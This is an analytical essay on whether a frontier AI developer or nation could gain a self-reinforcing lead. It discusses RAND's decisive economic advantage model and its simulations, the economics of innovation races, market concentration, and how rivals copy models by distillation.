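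Investing in a follower can make sense even if the leader will probably win. Suppose that the winner will be worth $1 trillion and the losers nothing. A follower with a 20% chance of winning is worth $200 billion on average, so its shares are cheap if the market values the company at $100 billion. A leader with a 60% chance is worth $600 billion on average, so its shares are expensive at a valuation of $800 billion. Some investors may also want a stake in every serious contender. Hanson suggested that developers could exchange shares for a similar reason, since a company that owns part of its rivals loses less if one of them wins.

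The same investors could make the lead larger. Davidson describes a company that automates AI research first, impresses investors with far better demonstrations than its rivals', and uses their money to buy the great majority of AI compute. If its methods are better, it can also get more out of each chip and afford to pay more for it. Once investors expect this, they may stop funding followers, which would make the expectation come true. They would also hesitate if they thought a successful follower would only start a price war with the leader. So outside money helps close the gap only if followers get enough of it and keep getting it through years of losses.

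### Suppliers and governments

Companies depend on specialist suppliers, though Hanson complained that people who write about the future often imagine small groups that can make everything they need. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that are essential for producing the most advanced chips, and Davidson points out that a country without access to them would have to rediscover all of ASML's progress. A supplier in that position can raise its prices when the leader earns more, or refuse the leader's terms and sell to a competitor. If the competitor is only six months behind, the supplier may not lose much by waiting for it to catch up.

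The leader could try to buy its suppliers, reserve their output years ahead or learn to do their work. Much of a supplier's strength lies in know-how that its employees have never written down. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI could turn such knowledge into a form that others can own and use, and so change who is best placed to control production. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't establish that an AI developer could replace a chip maker quickly enough to matter. That depends on how long the work would take even with excellent AI, because the developer would still need to build and test factories and machines.

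Governments control permits, courts and armies, and a company that threatened to become more powerful than its own government would give that government a strong reason to act. Carl Shulman, who contributed to the 2008 debate, thought that any American or Chinese president who understood such a situation would probably nationalize the company. Hanson said that if one AI's abilities rose rapidly over two years and the rise became visible after one, the rest of the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but not unprecedented.

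A company could also resist openly. Davidson expects it to warn of the economic damage from any disruption, fight antitrust cases in court and try to make the government depend on its services. These tactics might need to work for only a few months if progress were fast enough.

Government action doesn't necessarily spread power more widely. If a state nationalized the leading developer and kept it intact, the state would hold the lead, whereas breaking up the company or sharing its technology would disperse it. Kokotajlo now favors deliberate dispersal. In July 2026 his AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Even if governments have the power to carry out such a plan, they may not choose to, or may notice the danger too late.

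## A model of when a gap widens and when it closes

Copying, learning and reinvestment all act on a lead at once, so the outcome depends on how strong each is. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report by Tobias Sytsma (2026) for the American research organization RAND, combines these forces in a single model of two economies, a leader and a follower, in a world with AGI. Each economy could be a country or a bloc of allies.

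Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which feedback widens an early lead until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it describes which way the gap is moving, so a leader can have one while still only slightly ahead.

### Three gaps

The leader can be ahead in technology (how good its AI is), in deployment (how much of the economy's work AI does) and in hardware (the chips, data centers and power that run it). The model measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio of leader to follower. A ratio of 1.25 is a gap of 0.22, a ratio of 2 is a gap of 0.69, and a ratio of 100 is a gap of 4.6.

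Write Δx for the technology gap, Δz for deployment, Δh for hardware and Δy for income. The yearly changes are

dΔx/dt = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | What the technology gap does by itself: it shrinks if λx is negative and grows if λx is positive | −0.30 to 0.50 |
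| β | How much a lead in deployment improves the leader's technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much a lead in technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| τ | How strongly a lack of hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much a lead in income adds to the hardware gap | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |

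The sign of λx matters more than anything else in the table. A negative value represents copying and catching up. At −0.14, for instance, the technology gap halves in about five years if nothing else acts on it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which also models a leader and a follower, treats copying similarly, with diffusion closing a fixed fraction of the gap each month. A positive λx means that better AI speeds up the leader's AI research by more than copying helps the follower.

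The parameter β stands for learning by doing. It multiplies the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap, because an economy learns only from the AI it can run. If the leader is further ahead in deployment than in hardware, the term with τ pulls deployment back. Hardware is "scarce" in the model only in this sense, so a worldwide chip shortage that hit both sides equally would not count.

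Income depends on all of this and on ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. If investment quickly follows productivity, the income gap is Δx + Δz, or Δx + Δh when hardware is scarce. A leader with 1.25 times the follower's technology and 1.25 times its deployment then has about 1.56 times the follower's income.

### Two conditions for a widening gap

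The head start fades after a few months or years. From then on, the gaps close unless they sustain one another. For example, in the report's "stable gap" test case, each of the three gaps closes by 15% a year if left alone (λx, λz and λh are −0.15), and the other values are β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4 and μ = 0.05.

Suppose that hardware is plentiful and the technology gap is 1. It adds 0.4 a year to the deployment gap, which loses 15% of its size each year and so settles at 0.4 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.7. A deployment gap of that size adds 0.2 × 2.7, or 0.53 a year, to the technology gap, while copying removes only 0.15. The technology gap therefore grows. In general, it grows if

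β·ρ > λx·λz.

The left side is the strength of the loop between deployment and technology, which Sytsma calls the development flywheel, and the right side is the strength of copying and catching up. (Both λs are negative here, so their product is positive.) The flywheel doesn't require self-improving AI. The follower copies the leader throughout, but too slowly to catch up.

When hardware is scarce, better technology can't increase deployment directly, because the leader has no spare chips to run more AI. The loop has to go through income instead. Better technology raises income, income buys hardware, and the extra hardware runs more AI, from which the leader learns. In the same test case, a technology gap of 1 adds 0.05 a year to the hardware gap. The hardware gap closes by 15% a year, but hardware also earns income that buys more hardware, which offsets 5 points of that. It settles at 0.05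 ÷ 0.10, or 0.5, and adds 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10 a year, to the technology gap. Copying removes 0.15, so this time the gap closes. The general condition for it to widen is

β·μ > λx·(λh + μ).

This is the reinvestment loop, and the report calls the result a hardware moat. The loop is usually weaker than the flywheel because μ is at most 0.1 in the simulations, while ρ can reach 1. Scarce hardware therefore tends to protect the follower, but it doesn't guarantee that the follower will catch up.

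The report gives parameter values for four cases, which the table tests against both conditions.

| Case | β·ρ | λx·λz | Plentiful hardware | β·μ | λx·(λh + μ) | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Closes | 0.0005 | 0.06 | Closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Widens | 0.01 | 0.015 | Closes |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | Widens | 0.09 | 0.02 | Widens |
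| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 | −0.01 | Widens | 0.015 | 0.005 | Widens |

In the "scaling wall" scenario, leads decay quickly and the loops are weak, so the gap closes whatever the hardware. In the "intelligence explosion" scenario, a positive λx is enough to widen the gap, again regardless of hardware.

In the "stable gap" case, the gap looks stable only because hardware is scarce. With plentiful hardware, it would eventually grow by about 13% a year. With scarce hardware, it shrinks by about 2% a year and takes some 32 years to halve, so it looks almost constant over the report's 20-year simulation. The case is also close to the threshold above which the gap widens. If β and μ were both a fifth higher, the gap would widen (0.0144 against 0.0135), but too slowly to notice for decades.

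The "development flywheel" case has much stronger learning (β and ρ are both 0.9) and more reinvestment (μ = 0.1), which outweigh faster copying (all three λs are −0.2). Even with scarce hardware, its gap eventually grows by about 15% a year. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio, so the ratio grows faster and faster. At that rate, a ratio of 1.25 becomes 1.6 after five years, 2.8 after ten, 9.5 after fifteen and almost 130 after twenty. As with the growth equation in the Forethought post, most of the divergence comes at the end.

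### Why slow capital only delays the outcome

A more productive economy attracts investment in factories, offices and equipment, but building them takes time. The report compares an economy in which this capital adjusts at once with one in which it builds up gradually out of savings.

Capital accounts for 30% of income in the model, so a productivity gap initially produces an income gap only 70% as large. If the leader's combined lead in technology and deployment is a log gap of 1, its income is at first about 2 times the follower's. This rises to 2.7 times once the leader's capital has adjusted to its higher productivity. With 10% of capital wearing out each year, half of this adjustment takes about ten years, and the follower has a better chance to catch up during that time.

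When hardware is plentiful, capital has no effect on the loop between technology and deployment. It only determines how much income the leader gets from its lead, so slow capital can't stop the gap from widening.

When hardware is scarce, capital matters to the loop because lower income buys less hardware. But the threshold is the same whether capital adjusts quickly or slowly, because at the threshold the gaps stay constant and capital has unlimited time to adjust. Above the threshold, the gap widens more slowly when capital adjusts slowly.

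### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn uniformly at random from each parameter's range. The runs cover four lengths of head start, with fast and slow capital for each. The table shows results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Capital | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold within 20 years |
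|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A 100-fold income gap is extreme. To reach it in 20 years from equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. If the leader then put a tenth of its income into hardware, it would spend as much in one year as the follower earns in ten.

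The length of the head start barely affects how many runs converge, because whether the gap widens or closes depends on the feedback, not on the gap's starting size. A longer head start does let more of the widening gaps reach 100-fold in time. At the top of the range, a two-year head start makes the leader about seven times as strong as the follower in technology, deployment or hardware before any feedback begins.

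The runs in the middle column average an income ratio of only 1.3 after 20 years, which leaves the follower with about three quarters of the leader's income. The report's mathematical definition counts these runs as decisive economic advantages because their gaps will keep growing, but a follower that close has hardly lost the competition. Sytsma's later summary of the work, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, more sensibly reserves the term for runs that reach a 100-fold gap and are still diverging.

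Of the 2,024 runs that reached 100-fold, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx, meaning the technology was self-improving. Another 80 (4%) reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and the remaining two did so through the development flywheel alone. A flywheel usually raises deployment until the leader runs short of hardware, after which the leader has to rely on reinvestment.

Self-improvement was also faster. According to the summary, it took a median of about 10 years to produce a 100-fold gap, compared with about 14.5 years for the other routes. In some runs it took only three years.

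### How much the percentages can tell us

The 4,000 simulation runs sample λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so technology is self-improving in about 2,500 of the runs. The gap widens in every one of these because a positive λx breaks both conditions for convergence. Much of the result therefore follows from the choice of range.

The results are clearer when the runs are split by the sign of λx. The totals below are approximate because they are the values expected from the even draw.

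| Technology gap by itself | Runs | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows (λx positive) | 2,500 | None | 22% | 78% |
| Shrinks (λx negative) | 1,500 | 56% | 38% | 5% |

Without self-improvement, most gaps close and only about one in twenty reaches 100-fold. The report's headline figures average the cases with and without self-improvement, which differ greatly, so they are not probabilities. Someone who gave self-improvement a 10% chance and accepted the rest of the model would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13%.

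The upper limit for λx comes from a rough calculation that starts with AI software doubling in efficiency every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Automated research might make this four times as fast, which would add 3 × 1.4, or 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this software progress matters for technology as a whole and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up, though nobody has measured either fraction. Multiplying 4.2 by both fractions gives about 0.5.

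The result also does not fit the model's term λx, which multiplies the existing gap. The calculation gives the number of log points by which the leader would pull ahead each year, whatever the size of its lead. The calculation and the model agree only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good. The model understates the advantage from automated research when the lead is smaller than that and overstates it when the lead is larger.

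Better evidence would help show whether λx is likely to be positive at all. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI progress would speed up without more researchers or chips only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough figure for the period since the launch of coding agents is 9%, which they consider generous because it relies on Anthropic engineers' reports of their own productivity. They also think the figure has been rising.

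Below the 15% threshold, AI's help with research grows more slowly than the difficulty of finding further advances. A leader with no more researchers and compute than its follower would then see its percentage lead shrink even if nobody copied it. Above the threshold the lead would tend to grow, but fast copying could still outweigh this and keep λx negative.

Wider automation could change the answer. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of the research in other fields, and growth becomes explosive within six years. That result concerns total growth, but λx also depends on how much of the progress stays with the leader. A positive λx is a serious possibility, but this evidence does not support giving it a probability of five in eight.

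The model also sets no upper limit on performance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes how a follower can catch up when there is a ceiling, because the leader nears it first and then gains little from further effort while the follower keeps approaching. Sytsma notes that catching up might also get easier as the gap grows, since there is more to copy. The gap would then become large but finite instead of widening forever.

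### What a follower can still do

The report also tests two policies the follower could use to respond once the leader's income is five times its own. Each policy has a weak, medium and strong version.

"Full-stack denial" is meant to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware, for example with controls on advanced chips. The medium version reduces β and μ by 20%, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" is meant to keep the leader's products out of other countries' markets. Its medium version reduces β by 10% and ρ by 20%, and lowers λz by 0.02.

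| Policy | 100-fold gap averted, without self-improvement | 100-fold gap averted, with self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 30.1% | 3.0% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 67.5% | 6.2% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 92.8% | 11.5% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 14.5% | 0.6% |

Denial does little against self-improvement because it barely changes λx. If λx is 0.30, the medium version of denial lowers it to 0.26, and the technology gap still reinforces itself. Without self-improvement, the same policy weakens several links of the reinvestment loop at once. Containment mostly reduces ρ, which doesn't appear in the condition for scarce hardware, and reinvestment in hardware drives nearly all of these runs.

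The figures without self-improvement come from only about 80 runs. In these figures, a gap also counts as averted if it is still below 100-fold in year 20, even if it is growing. In the "development flywheel" case with scarce hardware, medium denial leaves β·μ at 0.058 against 0.034, so the gap continues to widen. But it grows by about 5.5% a year instead of 15%, and would take 19 years instead of 7 to go from 5-fold to 100-fold. The follower gains time, but would have to use it to change something else to stop the gap from widening.

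Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-improvement, where strong denial averts about a quarter of 100-fold gaps if the follower acts early enough, but only 11.5% once the leader's income is five times the follower's. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial works about equally well there from a range of early starting points and succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

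These results also fit poorly with the definition of a decisive economic advantage. If a follower with a fifth of the leader's income can still prevent a 100-fold gap in most runs without self-improvement, the leader's advantage was not yet decisive. The definition fits the runs with self-improvement much better.

### From countries to companies

The two conditions can also describe a pair of AI developers, but several parameters would be very different. A company can't impose export controls on its competitor, so governments would have to carry out policies like denial, for example through antitrust law or limits on compute.

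Reinvestment is much stronger in a company than in the simulated economies. The simulated values of μ correspond to economies that put between 0.3% and 10% of their output into AI hardware, whereas Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Two developers that reinvest on equal terms keep the same compute ratio, which in the model means that λh + μ is zero, and so is the right side of the second condition. If more compute also helps the leader learn even slightly faster, the gap widens.

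In the simulations, λh + μ is never positive and nearly always negative, so a lead in hardware fades unless a lead in technology supports it. Between companies, outside investors can also make a lead fade by funding the follower, which lowers μ because the follower's spending then depends less on its present income. In the "development flywheel" case with scarce hardware, μ would have to fall from 0.1 to below 0.036 for the gap to close. But if investors prefer the leader, they raise μ and the gap widens faster.

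Copying between companies is also faster than the simulations allow. Even at the lowest value of λx, −0.30, the follower needs 2.3 years to halve the technology gap. Sytsma based the negative values mainly on how quickly research loses its value in the wider economy, and notes that the model doesn't separately represent the movement of skilled people. A researcher who moves to another AI developer can bring years of experience at once. If hiring and other forms of copying let a follower halve the technology gap in less than about nine months, the gap in the flywheel case would close when hardware is scarce. With plentiful hardware, the follower would have to halve it in about two months.

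A business can switch AI suppliers far more easily than a country can change the technology its whole economy uses, so a small lead in quality can bring a company many more users. Zhang and Zhang (2026) model this competition in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*. They assume that, with four companies competing, a 1% improvement in one company's models raises its market share by about 1.9%. More users provide more data for improving the models, although the data lose value as users' requests change.

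Their condition for one company to take over the market has nearly the same form as the development flywheel, with data in place of deployment. Any small lead grows if the loop between users and data is stronger than the forces that weaken it. Otherwise, the companies stay close.

The paper treats obsolescence inconsistently. In the simulations, a company's models lose value faster the further it falls behind, which pushes companies apart, but the stability condition counts the same effect as a force that holds them together. The exact threshold is therefore unreliable, though the feedback loop is plausible.

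In one of Zhang and Zhang's simulations, four equal companies compete until one of them permanently raises its research effort by 50%. Within five years, that company has nearly the entire market. The other three keep to their original investment plans even as they lose almost all their customers.

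## Whether leaders or followers have more reason to invest

The RAND model treats reinvestment as a fixed share of income, but companies choose how much to invest. A leader with plenty of money may spend less on its next product than a rival does, because it already earns well from the current one.

Economists measure a firm's incentive to innovate as the difference between its profit with the innovation and its profit without it. In 1962, Kenneth Arrow used this measure to show that a secure monopoly has less to gain from innovating than a newcomer. Suppose a monopoly earns 100 from its product and could earn 150 from a new one that makes the old one obsolete. The monopoly would gain only 50, while a newcomer, with no existing profits to lose, would gain the full 150. Economists call this the replacement effect.

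Unlike the monopoly in Arrow's model, leading AI developers have to worry that somebody else will develop the new product first, and that can reverse his result.

### Paying to keep a rival out

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery imagined a monopoly and a newcomer bidding for the same patent by spending on research. Suppose the monopoly earns 100 if it stays alone, and the two firms would earn 40 each if the newcomer entered the market. The monopoly would lose 60, so it will pay up to 60 to keep the newcomer out. The newcomer would gain 40, so it will pay at most 40.

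The difference of 20 is the profit that competition would destroy, since one firm alone earns 100 and two competing firms earn 80 between them. The incumbent can outbid the newcomer whenever one firm alone would earn more than two competing firms together, which is usually the case because competitors cut prices to win each other's customers.

Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, lists the assumptions behind this result. The firm that spends the most must be almost certain to get the patent, the patent must keep everybody else out, and there must be no other way into the market. The newcomer must also be unable to sell the patent to the incumbent. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if a sale is possible, the firm that is better at research always wins the race. In the example, the patent is worth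 40 to the newcomer and 60 to the incumbent, so both would gain from a sale at 50. The monopoly survives, but the newcomer does the research and gets paid for it.

Large technology companies have made deals a little like this. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai, as Korinek and Vipra (2024) report in *Concentrating Intelligence*. Each deal weakened a possible competitor, whether or not the buyer intended it to.

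But no AI developer can keep everyone out this way. Paying to exclude one rival is worthwhile only if another doesn't take its place. If five newcomers would each pay up to 40 to enter, the incumbent would have to spend more than 200 to protect a profit of 100.

### When research might fail

Jennifer Reinganum replied in 1983 with a model in which spending makes a discovery more likely but can't guarantee it. A firm's chance of succeeding by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*ht*), where *h* is a success rate that rises with its spending. If *h* is 0.5 a year, the firm has a 39% chance of succeeding within one year and a 63% chance within two.

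While the race continues, the incumbent keeps earning from its old product. If it speeds up its own research, those earnings end sooner. How much this matters depends on whether a challenger would have ended those earnings anyway. The table reuses the earlier example, in which the old product is worth 100 and the new one 150, and simplifies Reinganum's model by ignoring timing.

| Chance that the challenger would otherwise have replaced the incumbent | Incumbent's gain from making the discovery | Challenger's gain from making it |
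|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 150 |
| 50% | 100 | 150 |
| 100% | 150 | 150 |

As the threat grows, the incumbent's gain approaches the challenger's but never exceeds it, so the challenger invests more. This result depends on the new product making the old one obsolete. If the old product remains a close substitute, an incumbent monopoly may invest more than twice as much as the challenger, according to Gilbert.

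Frontier developers face a serious threat of replacement, which puts them near the bottom of the table. OpenAI released seven updates to GPT-4 in less than 20 months, and Korinek and Vipra note that it repeatedly did so shortly after a rival took first place on a public leaderboard. OpenAI had little reason to hold back a better model to protect sales it was about to lose.

The replacement effect should slow a leader most once it is far ahead, because a developer with no close rival would be nearer the top of the table and might invest more slowly. But the effect would hardly matter to a company that expected an enormous prize. If the new product were worth 10,000 instead of 150, even a secure incumbent would gain 9,900 from it.

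Committing to investment in advance can also help the leader. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* shows that an incumbent has more reason to invest than any outsider if it can commit to its research spending and anyone may enter the race. Outsiders enter only while they expect to profit, so when the incumbent commits to spending more, some of them stay away. The extra spending therefore doesn't make its old product likely to become obsolete any sooner. Anthropic's long-term compute commitments might have some of this effect, although its largest competitors have made big commitments too.

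### Races in which past research counts

In Reinganum's model, a firm's earlier spending doesn't affect its chance of success today. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that such a contest isn't really a race, because nobody can pull ahead.

Now suppose a discovery takes exactly 100 units of research. The leader has done 60 and the follower 50, and each can do up to 10 more a month. The leader can always finish a month earlier, so even this small lead should make the follower give up at once. The leader can then slow down, as long as it stays ready to speed up if the follower returns.

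When success depends partly on luck, the follower has a reason to continue and may even work harder than the leader. Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a leader relies on the knowledge it has built up and cuts its spending. If each extra unit of knowledge adds less to the chance of success than the one before, the follower always invests more than the leader.

AI development has elements of both kinds of race. Scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance improves with more training compute, make some of the return on spending fairly predictable. That should discourage a follower that can't afford the compute. But the loser doesn't end up with nothing, because a developer with the second-best model can sell it and try again with the next one.

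### Learning from sales

A company can also invest by cutting its prices, if it learns to produce more cheaply as it sells more. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, modeled two firms that compete for one buyer after another. Each sale lowers the seller's later costs, until the seller has nothing left to learn. They found conditions under which the leader's dominance reinforces itself, but constructed examples in which it doesn't.

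Diminishing returns strongly affect whether leaders or followers have more reason to invest. Suppose a firm's costs fall by 20% each time its total sales to date double. A leader that has sold 400 units then has costs 36% below those of a follower that has sold 100. If each sells another 1,000 units, the leader's advantage shrinks to 7.5%. To keep its 36% advantage, the leader has to keep selling four times as much as the follower.

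Learning can also leave both firms poorer. They may compete so hard for early sales that customers receive more than the whole benefit of learning, and the leader gains market share without gaining profits to reinvest. If the follower can avoid fixed costs by leaving the market, such as the cost of training the next frontier model, the leader has a further reason to cut prices, because lower prices might drive the follower out.

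### General conditions for a growing lead

Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, brought many of these cases into a single model. They found that leaders invest more than followers if:

- a firm gains less from investing when its rivals invest more or are already in a better position;
- a firm gains more from investing when its own costs are already lower or its products better;
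- further improvements don't cost the leader much more than they cost its rivals.

A lead often makes investment more valuable because the leader has more customers. Suppose the leader sells 60 units and the follower 40, and a new process would save $1 per unit. If the process costs $50 to develop, only the leader will invest. But the leader may have made all the easy improvements already. If the next $1 saving costs the leader $70 to develop and the follower $30, only the follower will invest.

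These conditions are enough for firms that look only at current profits or fix their investment plans in advance. Patient firms may also invest to influence what their rivals do later, which can overturn the result when there are more than two firms. Frontier AI has at least three large developers, though their long-term compute contracts fix part of their investment plans.

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) found in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* that the gap between two competing firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined profits. If equal firms earn 40 each, but a firm far ahead earns 85 and its follower 5, combined profits rise from 80 to 90 as the firms separate, so the gap tends to widen. If their products differ enough for equal firms to earn 50 each, the gap tends to close. This is only a tendency, because several other effects influence the gap.

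Athey and Schmutzler note that a leader can invest more than its rival and still see its lead shrink if past investments lose their value quickly. In the example below, each developer keeps a fifth of its accumulated advantage from one year to the next. The leader adds 44 units a year and the follower adds 40.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 64 | 50 | 1.28 |
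| 2 | 56.8 | 50 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 55.4 | 50 | 1.11 |

The ratio eventually settles at 1.10, the ratio of their yearly investments. When models become outdated within months, the leader's past spending gives it little protection, and it has to keep outspending the follower by a wide margin.

Whether leaders have more reason to invest also depends on market growth. A leader that invests more usually gains market share if better products mainly take customers from competitors, but its share may stay the same or fall if they mainly attract customers who are new to the market. AI revenue has grown so quickly that many of the customers must be new.

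Most of this research leaves out spillovers, the benefits that one firm's research brings to others. Gilbert excludes cheaper imitation from his survey, and the learning models assume that each firm learns only from its own sales. Athey and Schmutzler mention in a footnote that spillovers can lead one firm to invest more when another does. A follower can also keep up on a smaller budget by copying, so a leader's larger research budget doesn't prove that its lead is growing.

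### How well frontier AI fits

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with digital platform markets, many of which began with fierce competition and ended with one or a few dominant companies. They attribute this concentration to economies of scale, network effects, user data and customers' reluctance to switch.

AI clearly has economies of scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes high upfront costs and small costs per query, but the small costs add up. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent 91 cents on research compute and 60 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue. If its sales had doubled with the same research spending, these costs would have fallen 30%, from $1.51 to $1.06 per dollar of revenue. If serving customers had cost nothing, as it nearly does for ordinary software, doubling sales would have cut the cost per dollar of revenue by half.

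The number of developers a market can support depends on whether profits grow as fast as the cost of competing. Suppose the whole market yields $60 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and each developer must spend $15 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support four developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples while profits only double, it can support two. If profits quadruple instead, it can support five.

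Korinek and Vipra couldn't tell in 2024 which would grow faster. Since then, Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its compute spending, and OpenAI's has grown about as fast as its own. The comparison is rough because compute spending includes the cost of serving customers, but it gives no sign that the market is becoming too small to support several developers.

Competition may weaken developers' reason to invest. *Power Couple?* (2026), a paper about AI and renewable energy, models two developers that first choose how capable to make their AI and then set prices. Competition can make revenue rise more slowly with capability, so each developer has less to gain from scaling up. If the market is too small to support both, the result is a monopoly.

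High fixed costs did not preserve OpenAI's early lead. In September 2023, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an earlier version of Korinek and Vipra's paper, found a strong tendency toward natural monopoly, where one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. GPT-4 was well ahead at the time, and OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on it, together held 69% of the generative AI market at the end of that year. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and OpenAI's best model had only about a 55% chance of beating Google's when users compared their answers. Anthropic, whose share in 2023 was too small to list separately, later overtook OpenAI in revenue.

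Network effects are much weaker for AI developers than for social networks, since a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins. Data from users can improve a model, but Korinek and Vipra don't consider it the main source of progress. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that data can favor the follower if extra data loses value quickly enough.

Zhang and Zhang are more worried about data. They argue that training on human feedback and on synthetic data, which AI models generate, has pushed the industry past the point at which the leader's advantage starts to reinforce itself. Human feedback may well give a developer with more users an advantage. Synthetic data are a poor example, because a developer can make them with compute instead of getting them from customers.

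Switching costs may help either the leader or the follower. Korinek and Vipra expect customers' inertia to protect a dominant developer, partly because people who pay a flat subscription fee have little reason to pay for another. But Athey and Schmutzler discuss a model by Alan Beggs and Paul Klemperer in which inertia helps the follower catch up. If the leader has 100 loyal customers and the follower has 20, a price cut of $1 costs the leader $100 and the follower $20 before either wins anyone new. The follower therefore loses less by cutting its price to attract new customers, who matter a great deal in a growing market. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by use and can leave at short notice, so inertia probably protects it less than it protects a developer that relies on subscriptions.

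Spending in 2026 doesn't settle whether leaders or followers have more reason to invest. Anthropic's compute spending grew faster than OpenAI's, but Anthropic trailed OpenAI in compute and led it in revenue, so it could count as either.

The condition on the cost of improvement looks like the hardest of Athey and Schmutzler's conditions for AI to meet. A leader has to discover new methods, while its followers can partly copy them or learn them from the people they hire. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model was among the top three on the public leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used.

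## How quickly rivals copy models and methods

Copying helps a rival only if it finishes before the leader has moved on. The rival can train on the answers of a leader's models, read the leader's papers, download models that others have published, hire the leader's staff or steal its files. Sometimes it is enough to learn that an idea worked. Each route gives the rival something different, and with most of them it must still spend a lot on compute.

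In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI tentatively judges that copying can make up for having several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

### Training on a leader's answers

A developer distills a model by sending it many questions, collecting the answers and training another model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the originals, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

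Distillation transfers ways of working more easily than knowledge, because the new model's training data includes only the facts that happen to come up in the original model's answers. In an early test, reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT. The models mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. Human raters liked their answers about as much as ChatGPT's, but the models improved little or not at all on tests of factual knowledge and programming.

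Distillation became more useful once models began to write out their reasoning before answering, because the copy could learn the steps as well as the result. The table shows the results of distilling DeepSeek's R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
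|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps 86% of its teacher's score on MATH, but on GPQA it does only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The MATH result alone would therefore overstate how much of the teacher's ability distillation transferred.

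Epoch AI's estimates of the compute saved by distillation vary just as widely, from several-fold on GPQA to more than a hundredfold on MATH. It guesses that the saving is several-fold across a broad range of abilities. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Its developers also used other techniques, so distillation explains at most part of the saving.

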